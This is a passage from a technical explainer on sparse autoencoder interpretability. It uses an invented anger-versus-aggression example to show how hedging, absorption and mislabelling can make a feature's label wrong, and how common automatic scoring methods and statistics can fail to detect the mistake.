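| Halfway | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The mixed feature has a tenth of the error of a clean one, so training strongly favours it. A sparsity penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ would add 20 to the clean feature's loss and 28 to the mixed one's, but that difference of 8 is small compared with the 180 reduction in error.

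The mixed feature responds at 1.41 to passages with both aggression and anger, and at 0.71 to passages with only one. All its strongest examples therefore contain both, and an explainer given mostly those examples has no evidence that the feature also responds to anger alone. "Aggression" and "anger" would describe the feature equally well, but each label would leave out the other concept.

The best direction falls exactly midway between anger and aggression because equal numbers of passages contain each. If 300 passages were angry, 200 aggressive and 180 both, it would have a cosine of 0.80 with anger and 0.61 with aggression. The gain from mixing depends on how much the concepts overlap. At a correlation of .48, mixing would still cut the error from 200 to 102. If the concepts were independent, only 4 passages would contain both, and mixing would reduce the error by 4 but add 8 to the penalty,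 so a clean feature would have the lower total.

### Hedging in experiments

Chanin and colleagues call this kind of mixing feature hedging, and they produced it in small experiments where the true concepts were known. They generated artificial activations from two concepts, A and B, whose directions were at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, and trained an SAE with a single feature on these activations. A was present 25% of the time. At first they varied only how often B occurred with and without A.

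| Relation between A and B | Chance of B when A is present | Chance of B when A is absent | What the feature learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | A alone |
| B occurs only with A | 20% | 0% | A with some B mixed in |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | A with some B mixed in |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | A with some B subtracted |

When B occurred only with A, the feature's cosine with B was about a quarter of its cosine with A, and a stronger sparsity penalty made no difference. For the positively correlated pair, a penalty 100 times stronger removed the mixing, because a feature with some B in it also responds when B occurs alone, and the penalty discourages these extra responses. Stronger penalties didn't help with negative correlations. For example, if tender passages are rarely aggressive, an "aggression" feature could have some tenderness subtracted from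 it and respond too weakly to a threat in a loving voice.

With two features instead of one, the SAE recovered both concepts cleanly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated. This supports the explanation that hedging comes from having too few features. But the positive correlation was only about 0.13, so the result provides little evidence about concepts that occur together as often as anger and aggression do in the invented corpus.

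In a real model nobody knows the true concepts, so the researchers needed an indirect measure. If an old feature has absorbed part of a missing concept, it should give that part up once the concept gets a feature of its own. They trained an SAE, made a copy, and added 64 new features to the copy. Then they trained both versions further on the same text and compared the decoder directions of the old features. For old feature $i$, let $\delta_i$ be its direction in the extended SAE minus its direction in the other one. The hedging degree is

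$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i \rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i \rVert\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of old features. $P_{\text{new}}$ keeps only the part of the change that lies in the space spanned by the 64 new directions, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ does the same for 64 random directions. Subtracting the second length removes the overlap that one would expect by chance, so a value above zero indicates hedging.

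The researchers measured hedging in SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2b. It was by far the worst in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer and fell steeply as the number of features grew, but no SAE reached zero. Hedging varied little between layers. The researchers also added a single feature to an SAE that had 8,192, and the new feature came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The existing feature that changed the most along the new feature's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly for such links. The "rel" feature had apparently been representing part of the style-sheet concept.

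Hedging degree is an average over a dictionary, so a value above zero doesn't show which features mix concepts or which concepts they mix. The procedure in the style-sheet case could show this for one feature. If an "aggression" feature lost a large component when a new anger feature appeared, it was probably a mixture. But this requires more training for every SAE, which takes a lot of compute, and someone would have to make sure that a new feature learns anger.

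A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have enough features for every concept and still mix concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated activations from 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average, and trained an SAE with 50 features, of which only 5 could be active at a time. Every feature mixed concepts. The SAE still had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than one they built by hand from the correct directions under the same limit (4.88). In a smaller experiment, they started training from the correct solution but set the limit slightly too low, at 1.8 active features instead of 2, and training moved the SAE away from that solution.

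A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that features are clean. The proposed remedy is to choose the number of active features at which decoder directions overlap least, measured by the average absolute cosine between pairs. This method gave the right number in the artificial data. In Gemma-2-2b, its result agreed with the number at which SAE features worked best as classifiers. By this standard, most commonly used SAEs allow too few active features. It isn't clear how much this matters in practice, because in the hedging experiments on real models the number of active features had only a minor effect compared with the size of the dictionary.

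### Splitting and absorption

Using a larger dictionary to counter hedging creates other problems, including feature splitting, where a concept that had one feature in a small dictionary has several in a large one. In an SAE with about 16,000 features, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that begin with a lower-case "l" and another for words that begin with a capital "L". They don't consider such splits a serious problem, since both features are easy to identify and together serve the same purpose as one. An "aggression" feature might split into physical and verbal aggression. The label "aggression" would be too broad for either, but it would not name a different concept.

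Absorption is harder to notice. In one SAE, a feature seemed to respond to tokens that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 as a classifier. But it didn't activate on "short". A feature for that word activated instead, and its decoder direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine with the probe for S was 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in the S direction.

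To check whether the model relied on this contribution, the researchers asked it to name the first letter of "short" while they removed features one at a time. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. The effect disappeared when they took the S component out of the feature's direction and removed only the remainder. The information that "short" begins with S had moved into the feature for the word itself.

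An SAE feature for "starts with S" can stop responding to the word "short" because the sparsity penalty increases with each active feature. "Short" always starts with S, so separate features for the word and its first letter would always have to be active together. If the "short" feature also encodes the first letter, the SAE can turn off the "starts with S" feature and reconstruct the activation just as well with one feature instead of two. In an experiment with four artificial concepts, the SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with another, more general concept, the feature for the general concept stopped responding when both were present.

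For aggression, the specific concepts might be stabbings, death threats or bar fights. If each has its own feature that also carries the general meaning, a feature that once covered all aggression would stop firing on the clearest cases. It might then fire only on slammed doors and raised voices, which look more like anger. Absorption could therefore move a feature towards a neighbouring concept without mixing the two concepts' directions, though nobody seems to have tested this.

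Hedging and absorption react to the size of the dictionary in opposite ways:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty |
| When it occurs | One of the concepts has no feature of its own | Both concepts have features |
| Relation between the concepts | Any correlation, positive or negative | One occurs only when the other does |
| Effect on the feature | Contains part of another concept | Misses cases it should respond to |
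| Larger dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed concept and cases where the general feature is still weakly active.

The invented corpus suggests that a strict hierarchy isn't necessary. With one feature for anger and one for aggression, an SAE can reconstruct every passage exactly. Their activations add up to 400, which gives a sparsity penalty of 40 at a $\lambda$ of 0.1. If a third feature halfway between them handles the 180 passages with both concepts by itself, the reconstruction is still exact, but the activations add up to only 295 and the penalty falls to 29. Training therefore favours a separate feature for angry aggression.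 The "aggression" feature is then active only on the 20 aggressive passages without anger, and anyone who used it to find aggression would miss 90% of the cases. Chanin and colleagues mention a similar argument by Demian Till, that an SAE which already has features for "red" and "triangle" may learn another for "red triangle".

Some newer SAEs are designed to limit both problems. A matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries together, so that the smallest has to rebuild the activations without the others. General features that skip cases then increase the loss, which reduces absorption, but the small inner dictionaries hedge more. Giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss can balance the two effects. In an artificial example with three specific concepts of equal frequency, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect features. When the frequencies differed, no single weight worked for all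 three. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds both correlations and hierarchies into its artificial data, so that designers can measure these errors against known answers.

### Why a cue can win over the behaviour

Besides a mixture of concepts or a part of the right one, a feature can also track something much simpler. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines features that other researchers had linked to reasoning. Written reasoning varies enormously, but certain words, such as "wait", recur. The paper's theorem describes how sparse coding treats such a recurring cue compared with everything that varies.

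They model the activation as a sum of two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The cue has a fixed direction $v_1$ and strength $a$. The varied part $g$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. Its average squared length is 1, so $b$ sets its size. The dictionary is perfect, with one feature for each of the $k$ directions, which are all at right angles to each other. The feature activations $z_i$ minimise the squared error plus $\lambda \sum |z_i|$.

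The result for the cue is simple: its feature has the activation $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. For the other features, the theorem gives an upper limit on the average of their summed squares:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\Big] \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every activation and sets anything smaller to zero. It reduces the cue only once, but it reduces the varied part in each of $k-1$ directions, where the typical size is $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. The number $u$ is the cut-off, $\lambda/2$, divided by this typical size. When $u$ is well above 1, the penalty removes almost all of the varied part.

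For example, if $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the cue and the varied part are equally large in the model, and the cue's feature has an activation of 0.9.

| Directions in the varied part | Typical size along each | $u$ | Share of the varied part that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | at most 48% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2 | at most 5.4% |
| 900 | 0.03 | 3 | at most 0.3% |

Ma and colleagues also prove a version for SAEs that keep only the largest $K$ activations. With 900 directions and 10 active features, at most 19% of the varied part survives. With 50 active features the limit is 94%, so in that case the theorem rules out very little.

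For aggression, the cue could be swearing. Suppose the aggressive passages in a collection, perhaps from online arguments, nearly always contain swear words, while the aggression itself takes many forms, including threats, ridicule, shoving and sabotage. Sparse coding would keep the swearing and lose most of the rest. A researcher looking for the feature that best separates these passages from ordinary text would find the swearing feature and might well label it "aggression". It would respond to a happy fan who swears at a last-minute goal and miss a debt collector who calmly breaks someone's fingers. Both the SAE and the explainer would contribute to the error, the SAE by losing most of the behaviour and the explainer by naming the cue after it.

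This depends heavily on the assumption that the varied part has a mean of zero, which means that aggressive passages have no direction in common apart from the cue. If the model has a general direction for intent to harm, that direction is as stable as swearing, and the penalty would treat the two alike. So the theorem is most worrying for behaviours that the model represents only as a loose family. Reasoning may be one of these, but aggression seems less likely to be, since hurting someone is a fairly compact idea. This is a guess.

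The other assumptions are also strong. The theorem assumes a given dictionary, so it doesn't show which directions training would find. A real SAE has far more features than the activation has dimensions, and could learn a separate feature for each common kind of threat. Ma and colleagues describe the theorem's value as motivational, and went on to test actual "reasoning" features with counterexamples. They also distinguish the effect from absorption, because the effect doesn't require one concept to be a special case of another.

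### A clean feature with the wrong name

The explainer can also mislabel a feature that the SAE has learned correctly. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "years of experience under her belt", but was labelled "belt". The examples all contain the word "belt", but a text about trouser belts would not activate the feature. Labelling an anger feature "aggression" is the same kind of mistake, except that the correct label is less obvious from the examples.

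FADE gives each label four scores. Clarity is high if the feature activates on texts that a language model writes from the label. Responsiveness is high if the feature activates more on real texts that fit the label than on texts that don't. Purity is high if the feature activates strongly only on texts that fit. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation can make the model write about the concept. The pattern of scores can help identify the source of an error. The "belt" label had low clarity but high responsiveness and purity. A feature that responded strongly to "each", but also to many unrelated words, scored lower on clarity and purity.

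Low purity can mean that a feature mixes several concepts, but Puri and colleagues also found it in a feature whose label was too broad. One way to tell which is the case is to write a new label and score that. If the scores recover, the feature was fine. The researchers did something similar when they wrote new descriptions for units in Llama-3.1-8B that already had published ones. The new descriptions scored slightly lower on clarity but much higher on responsiveness and purity. The units hadn't changed, so the published descriptions were at least part of the problem.

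### Anger and disgust

The best evidence on neighbouring emotions in SAEs comes from *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, by Shu, Singh and ElSherief. They gave seven Gemma and Llama models 9,870 short texts whose writers had reported their own emotion as anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise or disgust. They added the words "the emotion implied is:" after each text and recorded which SAE features were active on the last token.

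One study of six emotions kept, for each emotion, the features in the top 10% by average activation. It then set each feature to zero and measured how much the model's score for that emotion changed. It discarded features that affected all six emotions about equally. From the rest, it selected the smallest group that had nearly the full effect when removed together. The features' emotion labels therefore came from their effect on the model's answer, without an explainer.

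The researchers measured the overlap between two emotions with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features both emotions share divided by the number that belong to either. Anger and disgust overlapped the most, with an average of 0.12, followed by joy and surprise with 0.05. The overlap for anger and disgust was 0.19 in Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, and about 0.065 in the versions of Gemma-3-12B, the largest.

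These numbers look small partly because disgust has many more features than anger (38 versus 13 in Gemma-2-2B). If the index covers these whole sets, about 8 features are in both, which is more than half of the anger features. Anger and disgust features also tended to be active on the same texts, with an average correlation of .48. When the researchers copied the activations of disgust features into the processing of other texts, the model's answer often changed to "anger" instead of "disgust".

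It is unclear which kind of error this is, or whether it is an error at all. The models were poor at recognising disgust, with an average F1 score of 0.42, compared with 0.73 to 0.82 for fear, joy and sadness, which suggests the problem is in the models themselves. However, rescaling the selected features raised the score to 0.68, so the activations contained more information about disgust than the models had been using. The SAEs may have mixed the two emotions, since all had only about 16,000 or 32,000 features, and hedging is worse in small dictionaries. Repeating the study with much larger SAEs would help test this, because hedging should then decrease.

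The overlap may also come partly from the texts, as the researchers acknowledge. Each text had only one label, but someone who writes about a disgusting act of cruelty is often angry too. A shared feature could also represent something that anger and disgust really have in common, such as disapproval. In that case the feature would be clean, and only the label "anger" would be wrong.

Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without using an SAE, so their results are evidence about the model alone. The axis along which the directions varied most separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions. It accounted for 26% of the variance and correlated at .81 with human ratings of pleasantness. The next axis, with 15%, roughly separated calm from intense emotions. The model therefore represents emotions that are both unpleasant and intense, such as anger and hostility, in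 similar ways before an SAE is involved.

The directions respond to more than emotional words. When the researchers changed only the number in a message about a painkiller dose, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, the reading for "terrified" rose in later layers. They also found a separate direction for what they call deflected emotion, such as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them show anger. This suggests that the model represents anger and its expression at least partly separately. If a feature in that model failed to distinguish anger from aggression, the SAE and the label would be the first places to look for the cause.

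## Would the usual automatic scores notice the mistake?

If a feature tracks anger but is labelled "aggression", the label would probably still get an excellent score on the usual measures. In most pipelines, a scorer predicts from the label alone where the feature is active, and better predictions give the label a higher score. The label "aggression" predicts the activity of an anger feature well because the two concepts mostly occur in the same passages. In the invented corpus, it scores 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure, even with a scorer that makes no mistakes.

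### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation, the oldest of the three main methods, is the one that OpenAI used for neurons. The scorer predicts the activation on each token of a passage, and the score is the correlation with the real activations:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the feature's real activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the predicted activation, and bars denote averages over all tokens in the test passages. A feature is inactive on nearly every token, so a few random passages would contain almost no activity to predict. Researchers therefore usually use top-and-random sampling, which mixes the passages that activate the feature most strongly with random ones. When OpenAI scored its explanations of 307,200 neurons this way, just over 1,000 reached 0.8.

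Detection is simpler. The scorer gets the label and a few passages, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether all of them fit the label. In some passages the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature is active, and in the others they are not. Paulo and colleagues present five shuffled passages at a time in both methods. Their cost estimates below assume 100 passages per feature and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer.

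| Method | What the scorer gets | What it predicts | Score | Cost for 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Label and passage | Activation on each token | Correlation with the real activations | $3,600 |
| Detection | Label and passage | Whether the feature is active in the passage | Balanced accuracy | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Label and passage with marked tokens | Whether the marked tokens fit the label | Balanced accuracy | $676 |

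Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive cases that the scorer accepts and the share of negative cases that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. In detection, the positive cases are passages on which the feature is active, so the first share is the label's recall if the scorer judges correctly.

The methods can disagree, sometimes in informative ways. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as responding to verbs that connect a subject with further information, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scorer could use the label to identify the kind of word to expect, but so many passages contain such a verb that it couldn't predict which ones would activate the feature. Another feature, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could identify the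 addresses but not predict which parts of them the feature responded to. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings of how well a label described a passage and its active tokens. Fuzzing scores agreed most with the human ratings (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). This is reassuring, but a passage that contains both anger and aggression can mislead people as easily as models.

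### Which passages the scorer gets

EleutherAI released an early version of this pipeline in July 2024. For detection, the pipeline sorted a feature's activating examples by strength, split them into ten equal groups and drew five from each, which gives 50. It added 20 random passages on which the feature was inactive. Fuzzing used seven activating examples from each group, five with the correct tokens marked and two with other tokens marked, for a total of 70.

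EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, so it has high recall but low precision, while "stop after don't" has high precision but low recall because it leaves out "won't". A good test should penalise both labels. EleutherAI said its own methods are biased toward recall and that "counterexamples sampled at random are a weak signal for precision".

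Most texts have nothing to do with any particular feature. Paulo and colleagues found that most features are active on less than 0.1% of their data. Twenty random passages are unlikely to contain "stop", so neither the broad label nor the correct one will match any of them. Random passages therefore mostly test whether a label has roughly the right subject.

The 2024 version of fuzzing had another gap because all 70 passages came from the feature's activating examples. For an anger feature, every passage would contain anger, so the test could never include the calm debt collector who breaks someone's fingers, the kind of case that shows "aggression" to be wrong. EleutherAI also found on inspection that the scorer was very poor at recognising incorrectly marked passages, even though the wrong tokens had been chosen at random. Later versions include marked passages on which the feature is inactive,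 so they can include a case like the debt collector, but only by chance.

### The anger feature's score

In the invented corpus, the anger feature responds to exactly the 200 angry passages. The label "aggression" fits 180 of them and correctly rejects 9,780 of the 9,800 others. With a perfect scorer, the balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{180}{200} + \frac{9{,}780}{9{,}800}\right) \approx 0.95.$$

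The correct label would get 1.00. The mistaken label loses 0.05, almost all of it from the 20 passages with harmless anger, because each is one of only 200 activating examples. The 20 passages with calm aggression are equally strong evidence against the mistaken label, but they are among 9,800 inactive passages, so they lower the score by only 0.001.

A real test would use a sample. With EleutherAI's numbers, the label would fit about 45 of the 50 activating examples and the scorer would usually reject all 20 inactive ones, which again gives 0.95. The chance that the 20 inactive passages include even one with calm aggression is

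$$1 - \left(\frac{9{,}780}{9{,}800}\right)^{20} \approx 4\%.$$

Larger samples raise the chance of noticing the mistake only slowly. The chance is about 10% with the 50 random inactive passages in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which reports harder negatives separately, and about 18% with the 100 that Paulo and colleagues used. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses only four active and four inactive passages per feature. In that test, the label "aggression" would get a perfect score on the anger feature about 65% of the time.

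A score of 0.95 would not make anyone suspicious. In one of Paulo and colleagues' experiments, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and only a quarter scored above about 0.85. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) needed features with good labels to train another model, and they chose those that scored above 0.7 on both tests. Someone looking for bad labels by checking a dictionary from the lowest score to the highest would therefore reach this one near the end.

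Anger and aggression overlap heavily in the corpus, but a wrong label can score well with much less overlap. At a correlation of .48, the label "aggression" fits only about 98 of the anger feature's 200 activating examples, yet its balanced accuracy is still 0.74. That is as good as the median real label on detection, although a real scorer's mistakes would lower this label's score further.

Mistakes by the scorer also make the right and wrong labels harder to tell apart. Suppose it misjudges 15% of passages at random. With 50 active and 20 inactive passages, "anger" then scores 0.85 on average and "aggression" 0.81. But either score would typically vary by about 0.05 between samples, which is more than the difference between the two averages. Testing both labels on the same passages would reduce this problem, but most pipelines write only one label, so there is no second score to compare.

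### Different words in the same passage

Counting whole passages ignores where in the passage the feature activates, which could reveal that the label is wrong. In "Livid, she hurled the bottle", an anger feature might respond mainly to "Livid", while a scorer given the label "aggression" would predict activity on "hurled". Simulation can detect this difference even though the passage contains both concepts.

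Suppose the real activations on the five words are 8, 0, 3, 0 and 0, and the scorer predicts 2, 0, 9, 0 and 0. The correlation is only 0.35, which would be a useful warning. Adding 95 words of unrelated text, on which both the activations and the predictions are zero, raises the correlation to 0.54. The scorer is no better at distinguishing anger from aggression, but its score improves because it correctly predicts zero on the unrelated text.

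This kind of credit can be a large part of a simulation score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 400 of OpenAI's neurons, each with a test set whose first five passages were the neuron's strongest. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 everywhere else had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations. GPT-4's predictions from the explanations averaged 0.160. GPT-4 didn't know the order of the passages, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows how well a prediction can score just by separating strong passages from random ones. The strongest passages of an anger feature may all contain aggression, and then the wrong label separates them perfectly.

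Chen splits the correlation into a part that comes from differences between passages and a part that comes from differences between tokens within a passage. Reporting the within-passage part separately would make simulation more useful for the anger feature, but how useful would still depend on where the feature is active. If it responds throughout an angry scene, including on "hurled", the words it activates on are little evidence of which concept it tracks.

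Fuzzing also works with tokens, but its questions are easier. The scorer would see "Livid" marked in a passage and decide whether the word fits "aggression". A strict scorer might reject it, but one that has just seen other passages with "the" or "bottle" marked might well accept it.

### The choice of statistic

Some statistics would penalise the label more than balanced accuracy does. Let TP be the number of active passages that the label fits, FN the number of active passages that it doesn't fit, and FP the number of inactive passages that it fits. Two common alternatives are

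$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. IoU, or intersection over union, is another name for the Jaccard index. Neither formula counts the thousands of inactive passages that don't match the label, so those passages can't raise the score and obscure the errors.

The table compares four labels for the anger feature on the whole corpus. We assume that "emotional conflict" fits all 200 angry passages and 200 others, and that "shouting in anger" fits half of the angry passages and no others.

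| Label | Active passages it fits (of 200) | Inactive passages it fits (of 9,800) | Balanced accuracy | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 200 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Aggression | 180 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Emotional conflict | 200 | 200 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Shouting in anger | 100 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The label "emotional conflict" has a balanced accuracy of 0.99, although the feature is inactive on half of the passages that fit this label. A pipeline that selected labels by balanced accuracy would rank it above "aggression" and score it nearly the same as "anger". Its F1 and IoU are well below those of both other labels.

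These figures are for the whole corpus. On a test set with 100 active and 100 random inactive passages, F1 loses most of its advantage, because inactive passages that fit the label become rare in the sample. "Aggression" would get an F1 of about 0.95 and "emotional conflict" about 0.99, nearly the same as their balanced accuracies. F1 keeps its advantage only if researchers sample passages at their natural frequency or correct for sampling them differently. The score in *Beyond Token Scale* is also a harmonic mean, but it combines recall with the share of inactive passages rejected, so it has the same weakness as balanced accuracy.

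### Two sanity checks for the statistics

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 such measures. They first put the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies into a common form, in which each method compares two lists with one entry per input. One list contains the activations of a unit (a neuron or an SAE feature). The other records how far the labelled concept is present in each input, according to human raters, an existing dataset or a model. The methods differ in where the second list comes from, which inputs they use and which statistic they use to compare the lists. For instance, showing people the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and asking whether the label fits measures only recall.

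Their introductory example is a neuron that responds to pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU scores the correct label above all the others.

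The two sanity checks generalise this example. The missing-labels test starts from the correct concept and randomly unmarks half of the inputs marked as containing it, which imitates a label that is too specific. The extra-labels test marks random additional inputs until twice as many are marked, which imitates a label that is too general. A good statistic should fall in both cases. The researchers counted how often each statistic fell by more than 0.001, using units from vision and language models and simulated units that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a statistic had to fall by that much in more than 90% of cases in every version of the tests.

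Five of the 18 passed: F1, IoU, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The results for real units include several statistics that are common in work on SAEs:

| Statistic | Fell with labels missing | Fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
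| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

So both balanced accuracy, the usual score for detection and fuzzing, and top-and-random correlation, the usual score for simulation, fail to penalise labels that are too general. Rare concepts are the cause. For a perfect unit that is active on a share $\gamma$ of inputs, doubling the labels lowers balanced accuracy by

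$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

At a frequency of 2%, which is that of anger in the invented corpus, the loss is 0.01, as shown for "emotional conflict" in the earlier table. At 0.1%, the loss is 0.0005. F1 falls by a third at any frequency. The effect of frequency matters more for SAE features than for most other units because SAEs are designed to make features rare.

In a second experiment, the researchers used units with known functions, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and measured how reliably each statistic scored correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, F1 and IoU both averaged 0.81, balanced accuracy 0.80, and top-and-random correlation 0.66. Balanced accuracy therefore did almost as well as F1 here, though output neurons may differ from features inside a language model.

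### Why a neighbouring concept can still pass

Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient for a statistic to be reliable. This matters here because each test changes a label in only one direction, with one producing a subset of the correct concept and the other a superset. Aggression is neither a subset nor a superset of anger. The label misses 20 active passages and also includes 20 inactive ones.

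Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most real failures are labels that are too specific or too general. They count spurious correlations as labels that are too general, because not every input with the labelled concept activates the unit. They also repeated the tests with real categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, and the same statistics passed. This supports using the random tests to model errors like confusing "dog" with "animal". But neither WordNet's hierarchy nor the random deletions and additions cover concepts that merely occur together.

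A third test could imitate neighbouring concepts by swapping labels. For a perfect unit, it would remove a share $s$ of the correct labels and add the same number to random other inputs. The results would be

$$\text{recall} = \text{precision} = F_1 = 1 - s, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1-s}{1+s},$$

while balanced accuracy would fall to about $1 - s/2$. With $s$ at 0.1, this gives the scores of "aggression" in the invented corpus. Every one of these statistics falls, so all would pass the new test, including recall, precision and balanced accuracy, which failed the original ones.

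Changing the statistic therefore helps less for neighbouring concepts than for labels that are too general. How much the mistake lowers the score depends mainly on how often a test passage contains one concept without the other. If only 1% of angry passages lacked aggression and the same number of aggressive passages lacked anger, a feature that perfectly tracked the wrong concept would still have an F1 of 0.99, and no formula could make up for the shortage of passages with only one of the two.

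An F1 of 0.90 also doesn't distinguish a slightly imprecise label from a label for something else. A label that names the right concept but is slightly too narrow, fitting 164 of the 200 angry passages and nothing else, would get 0.90 as well. McCann makes the related point that a detection score depends only on the label and on where the feature is active, so it can't show whether the label describes another feature equally well or better.

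### Scores without the label

Chen's study raises a more basic doubt about what a high score proves. It covers 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Each run typically has 20 active and five inactive passages. The software marks a fixed number of tokens in the inactive passages, usually more than in the active ones (3.6 against 1.9 on average). Given the run's fixed number, a rule that only counts marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. A version of the rule that inferred the number from the run's marks still reached 0.905.

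There is little sign that the scorers used this shortcut. When Chen gave the inactive passages the same pattern of marks as the active ones, the rule did no better than chance, while the score from a Llama model changed by only 0.001. The study also found no proof that published rankings of features are wrong. Still, a fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence about the label unless the test rules out such shortcuts.

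Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a label only if it beats every rule that ignores the label, and stops beating them when the scorer is given another feature's label. In one simulation test without the position shortcut, a commercial model averaged 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it clearly used the labels. But "aggression" would also pass this check on the anger feature, because a shuffled label would be something like "plural nouns" or "web addresses", and "aggression" is far more useful than either. The check would be much harder to pass if the replacement label were "anger".

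### Intruder tests

A poor score can result from a problem with the label, the scorer or the feature, so some researchers prefer to leave the label out. In the intruder test by Paulo and Belrose, an evaluator gets five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature, and the tokens where it is active are marked. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and has random tokens marked. The evaluator has to pick out the intruder, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the activation range, and the feature's score is the evaluator's average accuracy across all ten.

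Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves for 105 features from SAEs on a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the activating passages came from the strongest tenth. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. Claude tended to score lower than the humans, which suggests that it wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see.

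They also tested example embedding scoring, a method that takes less compute and replaces the evaluator with a small model that turns each passage into a list of numbers. A feature scores well if a new activating passage is more similar to its other activating passages than to passages that don't activate it. These scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human results after the researchers trained the small model for the task, and 0.42 without that training.

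An intruder test measures whether a feature's examples share a recognisable pattern. A clean anger feature would score very well, because almost any evaluator given four passages about furious people and one about a bus timetable would pick out the timetable. The test doesn't use the feature's label, so the score would be the same whether the label was "anger", "aggression" or something unrelated.

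The result can still help locate some errors when combined with a detection score. If people can easily find the intruder but the label predicts activity poorly, the label is probably wrong. This works for the feature that responds to "under her belt" but is labelled "belt", provided that the test passages include ordinary belts, but not for the anger feature, where both scores would be high. Across the 105 features, the language model's intruder scores correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.78, which suggests that fuzzing largely measures how coherent a feature is.

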